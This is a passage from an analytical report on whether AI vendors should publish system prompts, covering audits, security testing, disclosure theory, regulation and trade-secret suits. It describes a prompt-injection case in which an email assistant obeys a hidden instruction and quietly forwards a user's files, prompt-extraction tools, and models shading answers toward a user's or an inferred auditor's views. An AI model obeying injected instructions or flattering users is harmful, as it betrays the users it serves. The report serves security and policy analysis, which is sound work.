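| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Five of the six models varied their descriptions more when the user's identity was in the system prompt than when the user stated it, and the effect was greater in each developer's larger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that centrists serve to maintain a status quo of inequality and exploitation, but it described them neutrally when the user stated the same identity.

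In a second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority, such as four patients waiting for an organ transplant, in each of 40 scenarios. In five of the six models, again, the rankings differed more from a baseline with no stated identity when the identity was given in the system prompt.

These results probably overstate the effect of placement, because the two conditions also differed in wording. In one, the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". In the other, the user only said, for example, "I am a socialist", and the system prompt called the model a helpful assistant. A model that gives a socialist a socialist's view of centrists may be obeying the extra instruction. To isolate placement, the researchers would have to put the same sentences in both positions.

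The experiment still shows why auditors would want the prompt. A company could add such a sentence to make its product feel more personal, and users would get slanted descriptions or different priorities without knowing why. An auditor could measure the slant from the answers alone, but would need the prompt to remove the sentence, repeat the test and tell the company whether deleting it would help. Neumann and colleagues conclude that audits should cover system prompts as well as training data and outputs.

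### Testing what the tools do

Patsakis and colleagues advise security testers to examine a product's tool calls and data handling as well as its refusals. The product's reply may not show what it did. For example, an email assistant could follow an instruction hidden in a message, forward the user's files to a stranger, and then give a good summary of the message.

A tester who has the prompt can list the tools that send data out or change something, and note when the model may use each one. She can then set up a test account with invented data, put an instruction the assistant should not follow in material it reads, and check the outbox and files afterwards. Without the prompt, she might never learn that the assistant has a tool for forwarding messages. In the *QueryIPI* experiment, attackers did far better with an agent's prompt than without it, which suggests that testers who don't have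 the prompt could badly underestimate the risk.

This advice applies to chatbots too. Patsakis and colleagues searched prompts for 13 kinds of ability, such as running code, editing files or controlling a browser, and found 12 of them in prompts from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also scored the prompts by how much they let the model do on its own. Anthropic's chat prompts took 18 of the top 25 places, but that number is inflated because the collections contain many versions of Claude's prompts. A prompt can describe a tool that isn't switched on, so a list of abilities taken from the prompt is only a starting point for tests.

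A simpler security check is to search the text for passwords. An automatic checker flagged 4 of the 407 files in the corpus as containing secrets, but when the researchers looked, they found only instructions for handling credentials.

### Has outside reading led to corrections?

In the one clear case, from February 2025, users asked Grok to explain its thinking about who spread the most misinformation on X, and its answer revealed an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Trump. Igor Babuschkin of xAI confirmed on 23 February that an employee had made the change. He wrote that the company had reverted it "as soon as it was pointed out by the users".

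Several other cases come close but don't qualify. Reporters had read Grok's published instruction about politically incorrect claims before xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt, but by then Grok's posts had also caused an international scandal. The change that stopped Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions followed complaints about its searches. In Mason's study, a model that read Gemini CLI's prompt found that compressing a long conversation could lose saved information. Google patched the symptom but had found the problem independently.

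Public scrutiny of a prompt can also have no visible effect. In August 2025 Zechner noticed that Claude Code's prompt contained the same security policy twice, and Mason found a duplicate security policy in the version he studied in February 2026. Anthropic evidently didn't remove the repetition in those six months, though it may be harmless or intended for emphasis.

The true count is probably higher than one, because vendors have little reason to credit outsiders when they quietly edit a prompt, and a private report would leave no public trace. Even so, one is a small number given how many prompts are available to read.

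### What outsiders still can't do

An outsider who finds a bad instruction can't edit the vendor's prompt. Claude Code users can change the copy on their own machines, but users of a hosted chatbot can only complain and wait for the vendor to fix it. Publicity seems to help, as it did in February 2025, but it works best for faults that embarrass the company.

Partial publication can mislead an auditor who treats it as complete. An auditor who reviewed xAI's public repository on 8 July would have missed at least one of the lines the company later blamed. Anthropic leaves tool definitions out of its published chat prompts, so a security test planned from them would miss most of the tools. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, worried in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that xAI's publication might be "transparency theater". She also wanted companies to disclose when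 they manually adjust a model after training, which a published prompt wouldn't show.

Outsiders can also misread what they see. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's Grok, refused to reveal its prompt, citing its instructions. Willison first treated the report as a step away from openness, but then added that the cause might be a display fault, because the interface seemed unable to show the tags in the prompt. He also couldn't tell whether the text that appeared was Heavy's own prompt or the regular Grok 4 prompt, found by a web search.

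Many faults are easier to find by testing a model's behaviour than by reading its prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users, identical except for their politics, who revealed their views in small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Grok 4.3 leaned further to the right than Grok 3 and no longer accommodated liberals on abortion. If every user gets the same prompt, reading it might not reveal that their answers differ. But the audit can't show whether the differences between the two versions came from changes to the prompt or to the training.

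Behavioural audits can also be distorted. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans when given the prompts from earlier audits. The paper attributes part of this to the models inferring who was asking and what answer that person would like. Auditors therefore need to vary the apparent questioner and, ideally, test the product with its real system prompt.

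Kröger and Barkett try to detect when a vendor changes something by asking a model the same general questions before and after a possible change, then using the shuffling test to decide whether the answers differ by more than chance. With short invented prompts, the method correctly distinguished steered from unsteered models in 95% to 100% of trials, even when the prompt told the model to keep its beliefs implicit. It also made no mistakes with a real Grok 4 prompt of normal length, though all 50 of those trials used the same prompt and at most one altered version.

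The method can raise an alarm without access to the prompt, but it doesn't show the cause. In earlier work on the same test, even spelling mistakes in a prompt could produce a detectable difference. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, an auditor who checked 20 topics every day could also expect about one false alarm a day by chance. If the vendor published its complete prompt with a dated history, she could check the history after each alarm to see whether someone had corrected a typo or added a political instruction.

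## When does publishing a system prompt reduce harm?

Publishing a system prompt reduces harm when it helps defenders prevent more attacks than it helps attackers carry out. This is most likely for text that most attackers already have, and least likely for the exact conditions that trigger a safeguard. Long before AI, people debated whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more, and their answers suggest that a vendor should decide separately for each part of a prompt.

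### Ciphers, minefields and firewalls

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that only the key to a military cipher should have to stay secret. Armies had begun to send messages by telegraph, so many people needed to know the encryption method, and sooner or later the enemy would capture it. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than it can replace the whole method.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the method, but they don't have to publish it. A vendor can follow this principle by keeping passwords out of its prompt and enforcing its limits in code, and still decline to release the text.

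Kerckhoffs's principle also fits system prompts imperfectly, because nothing in a well-written prompt works as a key. A good cipher stays secure as long as its key is secret, but a model can obey a malicious web page even if its prompt has never leaked. Kerckhoffs also worried that a captured method would be hard to replace. That is less serious here, since a vendor can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, but the new version will usually describe most of the same tools, so an old copy remains useful.

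In 2004 the law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the cryptographers' dislike of secrecy with the military's reliance on it. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
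| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In the information-sharing case, it makes sense to tell trusted defenders and nobody else.

Swire thought computer security often differs from military security because attackers can keep trying. A hidden minefield works well against soldiers who cross it once. Hackers can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and learn from each attempt, so its secrets don't last. Attackers can usually keep trying to extract a system prompt too, since anyone can open a chatbot and ask again.

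Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, thought Swire had confused two meanings of "attack". In *Re*, a reply to Swire on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) explained that researchers normally look for flaws in a copy of a program that they control completely, and that breaking into somebody else's computer comes later. Web applications are one of the few exceptions, because researchers have to study them on another company's machines.

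A hosted chatbot is more like a web application than Aitel's usual case. Every attempted attack reaches the vendor's servers, where the vendor may notice. But an attacker who has the prompt can use it with the same model through an API and practise there, among the traffic of thousands of other developers. Publishing a hosted product's prompt therefore gives attackers some of the freedom they have with downloaded software, which weakens Swire's argument for openness a little.

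A different objection, from *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack, 2004), is that defenders who use Swire's model have to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, which is hard. A defender who guesses too low will rely on a secret that attackers already know. Some information also circulates in an underground market, and outsiders can't tell how well that market works. For example, a vendor can read what Pliny posts, but it can't count the people who extracted the same prompt and told nobody.

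Shostack also said that attackers may need only enough information to get started. Swire replied that this would weaken the case for secrecy. The *QueryIPI* results fit his reply, because a related prompt from a public collection helped attackers about as much as the real one did.

### The argument about AI research

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Researchers who released similar models defended their decision with arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build their own models anyway, and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that such arguments don't automatically apply to AI.

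They start with counterfactual possession, the possibility that an attacker would get the knowledge without the publication. They say publication matters most to attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because a government's hackers may gain nothing from a publication that helps many weaker groups.

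AI agents have probably changed who is in that zone for system prompts. Tools like JustAsk let less skilled people extract a prompt, so fewer attackers need the vendor to publish it. But an attacking model can read a published prompt and write the attack, as in *QueryIPI*, so publication may now help people who couldn't have used the text before.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a good fix exists and how easily it reaches everyone who needs it. They contrast software with mechanical locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths thought he was irresponsible, but in his own field, computer security, publishing a flaw was normal because vendors could usually repair it.

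System prompts are closer to software than to locks, with some important differences:

| Condition in favour of publication | Typical software flaw | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would get the knowledge anyway | Often | Often, though some new flagship models resist extraction |
| A complete fix is available | Usually, within weeks | For bad wording, yes; for a model that obeys injected text, no |
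| The fix reaches everyone | Through automatic updates | At once in a hosted product |
| Publication brings in people who can help | Yes | They can find problems, but only the vendor can edit the prompt |

The vendor's control over the product speeds up repairs, but it weakens one of the usual arguments for publication. Swire thought disclosure was most useful when defenders are scattered and no central authority can put a defence in place. A chatbot vendor is such an authority, and its staff already have the prompt. The scattered defenders are the business customers who build on the model and other vendors who could copy a good safeguard.

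Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security, mainly because AI often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice.

Some rules in system prompts depend on trusting what users say. If a coding agent helps people who say they are authorised to test a system's security, an attacker can get help by making the same claim. The vendor could prevent this by refusing everyone, but honest security testers would then lose the help.

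### A break-even test

A simple model shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, with three quantities:

- *q* is the share of attackers who would have the text even if the vendor didn't publish it.
- *a* is the increase in attack success, in percentage points, that the text gives the other attackers.
- *d* is the decrease in attack success that defenders achieve because of the publication.

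Suppose attackers without the text succeed in *s* percent of attempts. If the vendor keeps the text private, a share *q* of attackers has the advantage anyway, so the average success rate is *s* + *qa*. If the vendor publishes, every attacker has the advantage but defenders improve, and the average is *s* + *a* − *d*. Publication reduces harm if the second number is lower, which simplifies to:

*d* > (1 − *q*) × *a*

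The table shows how many points defenders would have to gain for publication to break even. One column uses an advantage of 4 points, and the other uses 50, the average gain from the full prompt in the *QueryIPI* simulation.

| Attackers who would have the text anyway | Text adds 4 points | Text adds 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 5 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 40 |

So a text can be very useful to attackers and still be fairly safe to publish, provided nearly all of them have it.

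The model assumes that all successful attacks do equal harm and that publication doesn't lead to more attempts. The second assumption matters a lot. Suppose *s* is 10%, *a* is 4 points and *q* is 0.9, so the average success rate without publication is 13.6%. If publication also leads to 5% more attempts, defenders have to reduce the success rate by about 1.05 points instead of 0.4 to prevent an increase in successful attacks.

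The model also has no term for time. Attackers can use a prompt the day it is published, while defenders need time to find a problem and fix it. Suppose *a* is 4 points, *q* is 0.9 and *d* is 1 point. Compared with keeping the prompt secret, publication then raises attack success by 0.4 points before the fix and lowers it by 0.6 points afterwards. If the fix takes six weeks, it takes another four to offset the earlier increase. Publication would therefore reduce average attack success for a prompt that stays in use for three months, but increase it for one that the vendor replaces after eight weeks.

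Nobody has measured *q*, which is a share of attackers. Serpa and colleagues extracted their secret code from 86% of usable models, but that figure doesn't show how many attackers would extract a prompt, since some won't bother even when they could. Once a collector posts the text, though, anyone who searches for it can get it.

People who post prompts sometimes argue that someone else would have posted them anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this kind of argument for researchers, because everyone in a field could use it. They propose that each researcher ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. A vendor, however, can't control the collectors, so it can reasonably count their posts when it estimates *q*.

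The value of *d* is even less certain. In the one well-documented case where outsiders learning an instruction led to a correction, the change addressed Grok's slanted answers about Musk and Trump and didn't make Grok harder to attack. If *d* is close to zero, publication passes the test only where (1 − *q*) × *a* is also close to zero.

But the test covers only attacks, so it leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as being able to trace a biased answer to its cause or learn that a product has changed. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise limit their framework to security and treat it as one part of a decision. A vendor could reasonably publish a system prompt that narrowly fails the test if the other benefits are large.

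### Behaviour rules, tools and safeguards

The parts of a prompt differ so much in *q* and *a* that a single test for the whole document would be misleading. The numbers below are guesses, chosen only to show how much the results can differ.

| Part of the prompt | *q* | *a* | Defenders must gain more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | 0.8 | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Tool definitions in a program on the user's machine | 0.95 | 20 points | 1 point |
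| Tool definitions in a company's private agent | 0.2 | 20 points | 16 points |
| Conditions that trigger a safeguard | 0.1 | 30 points | 27 points |

Behaviour rules cover matters like tone, political even-handedness and medical advice. Most of them reveal little to an attacker, and they are the rules that users and auditors most want to read. In Swire's terms, they are close to the public domain for security purposes, so the case for publishing them rests mostly on benefits other than security. Publishing exceptions to refusals requires more care.

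Tool definitions could help attackers a great deal, so whether publishing them reduces harm depends on who already has them. Anyone willing to inspect Claude Code can read its prompt, so an official copy would do little to weaken Anthropic's security. By contrast, outsiders may not know that a bank's private agent can move money between accounts, and the bank can hire testers and show them the definitions without telling anyone else.

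Safeguard conditions are the best candidates for secrecy. Shevlane and Dafoe note that attackers can use some defensive knowledge to improve their attacks, for instance by using a detector's design to evade it. They cite Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers filtered out the articles that a detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

A vendor can disclose that a safeguard exists, much as Anthropic does in the Opus 5 prompt, and still keep the conditions that trigger it secret, preferably in software on its own servers. Users then know why another model may be answering.

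### Who should be able to read a prompt?

Willison wants vendors to publish everything, including the feature blocks, which he calls "crucial portions of the system prompt". He wants this mainly because the prompts help him get more out of a product and see what has changed.

Pliny's reasons are more political. In the introduction to his public collection, he argues that people need to understand a model's input before they can trust its output. On this view, a company that shapes millions of answers with hidden text has power that the public can't check.

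Neither argument resolves the concern about safeguard conditions, which are useful mainly to people who want to avoid them. Pliny also departs from normal practice in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually gives the vendor time to fix it before telling the public. He posted Fable 5.1's prompt within hours of the model's release. Warning the vendor first could matter when the text shows how to get around a filter, though it would be pointless for a rule about bullet points.

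Anthropic publishes its chat product's behaviour rules but few of its tool definitions, which looks sensible under the break-even test. But collectors have posted long texts that appear to contain those definitions, so withholding them now protects less than it seems to, and it still leaves auditors without a text they can rely on.

OpenAI treats confidentiality as the default, so a business customer doesn't have to ask for its instructions to be kept private. In the Model Spec, OpenAI classes system and developer messages as privileged, and its models should not reveal them word for word or in a form that would let someone reconstruct them. The models may still answer some questions about their configuration, such as which tools they have, unless a developer marks that information as proprietary.

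Keeping a system prompt secret is easy to justify as one layer of defence among several, because it takes little effort and may force an attacker to make more attempts. Shostack's point about private knowledge is a good reply, because the vendor can't see when the secrecy has failed. If staff assume that the prompt is still secret and put off a permission check, the secrecy has made the product less safe.

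Other companies defend secrecy as a property right. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, claimed in a lawsuit that a system prompt is "a proprietary and extremely valuable asset for any AI company", according to the legal articles site JD Supra. Zheng and colleagues find it paradoxical that companies put considerable engineering work into their prompts and then leave many of them easy to extract.

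Swire's later article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats commercial secrecy separately. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, a company's incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent effects, one on security and one on competition. A prompt can therefore be harmless to publish but valuable to a rival. A vendor that withholds it for that reason has an ordinary business interest, which isn't evidence that publication would be dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Mistral publish the prompts of their command-line agents, so they evidently don't think the prompts account for most of those products' value.

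The last option is to show the prompt only to vetted auditors. Nobody prominent seems to argue that auditors should be the only outside readers of every prompt, but the EU's Code of Practice works roughly this way, and Shevlane and Dafoe mention sharing sensitive knowledge only among researchers. This option does well on the break-even test because no new attacker gets the text if the auditors keep it private, so even a small improvement in defence is worth having.

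A few vetted auditors will notice less than millions of users. Grok's users discovered the instruction about Musk and Trump by asking about its answers. An auditor who had approved the prompt a week earlier wouldn't have seen the change. Auditors also rely on the vendor to give them the prompt the model really uses. Vetted access therefore makes most sense for safeguard conditions and private tools, with the behaviour rules published for everyone.

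### What governments require

No general law in the United States or the European Union appears to require vendors to publish their system prompts, but both have rules under which officials may see them.

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents, so a vendor can comply without handing over its prompt. It also directed the office to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable.

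The budget office's December 2025 guidance requires agencies to obtain some basic documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable-use policy. An agency that needs to know more can ask for further information, including about system prompts. The vendor gives this information to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require either to publish it.

This arrangement suits the purpose of the order, since an official could find a political instruction by reading the prompt. Reading the prompt would not reveal a slant that came from training. The arrangement also helps only the agency that asked, even if millions of people use a product with the same instructions.

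The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies that make general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The act doesn't require them to publish their system prompts, and officials who receive confidential business information must protect it.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to include system prompts in their reports to the AI Office, but only for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories also agree to publish summaries of their reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, but they may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore never see the system prompts that companies give the AI Office.

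### Can a system prompt be a trade secret?

US trade-secret law protects valuable information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and others can't readily discover it by proper means. Publication ends that protection, so a vendor that publishes its behaviour rules can no longer claim them as a trade secret, though it may still claim the tool definitions it withholds.

OpenEvidence tested this law in February 2025 by suing a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access its product and prompting the product to reveal its system prompt. OpenEvidence also claimed computer fraud and breach of contract.

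Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2025. According to JD Supra, it argued that OpenEvidence hadn't shown that Pathway accessed anything nonpublic, and that questioning a product through its public interface was lawful reverse engineering. The defence is serious because the federal trade-secret statute expressly says that reverse engineering is not an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. In a statement to Law360, Pathway called the suit "without precedent" and an attempt to slow its progress in the market.

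Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, compare a system prompt with the source code of ordinary software. A company can sell a program to the public and keep its source code as a trade secret, partly because the program is hard to reverse-engineer. A system prompt also sits behind a product that the public can use, but a model may reveal its prompt when asked, and a court could decide that anything a legitimate user can get that way is readily discoverable.

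The vendor could still win if the court considered the extraction method improper. Gershenson and Pope think this is more likely where extraction directly breaks the product's terms of use, since the statute treats the breach of some duties as improper. If courts instead treat extraction as reverse engineering, Gershenson and Pope expect new companies to build products on their competitors' information. Vendors might respond with stronger defences, which would make extraction harder and strengthen their claim to have taken reasonable measures.

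This gives vendors a legal reason to protect a prompt even if secrecy does little for security. It also makes the extraction experiments relevant in court. A vendor would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable measures if its model disclosed the prompt in reply to one plain request, but would have a much better case if the model had resisted thousands of attempts.

Because the OpenEvidence case involved allegedly stolen credentials, a judge could easily have ruled that posing as a doctor to get into a restricted product was improper, without deciding whether an ordinary user may ask a public chatbot for its instructions. Even if OpenEvidence had won, researchers and prompt collectors might have learned little about their own legal position.

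The court never got that far in the original suit. Doximity, which runs a network for doctors, bought Pathway on 29 July 2025 for about $36 million, according to its quarterly report for June 2026 (Doximity, 2026). OpenEvidence had already sued Doximity in June 2025 over similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October "without prejudice", which left it free to bring the claims again. OpenEvidence said it would be more efficient to pursue them in the suit against Doximity.

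OpenEvidence amended its complaint against Doximity on 29 October 2025 to add Pathway. By then, Doximity had filed its own claims against OpenEvidence for false advertising and defamation. Manganis (2026) reports in *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* that the three companies told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had reached a settlement in principle. Such a settlement isn't final until the parties agree on all the terms.

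A third suit, against Veracity Health in California, concerned a breach of OpenEvidence's terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the two companies told the court of a settlement in a letter on 31 October 2025.

None of the three suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret or whether extracting one through conversation is lawful. Gershenson and Pope advise companies not to rely on traditional legal standards to protect sensitive information in AI tools. They also warn people who extract such information that they may be liable, especially if they break the terms of use.
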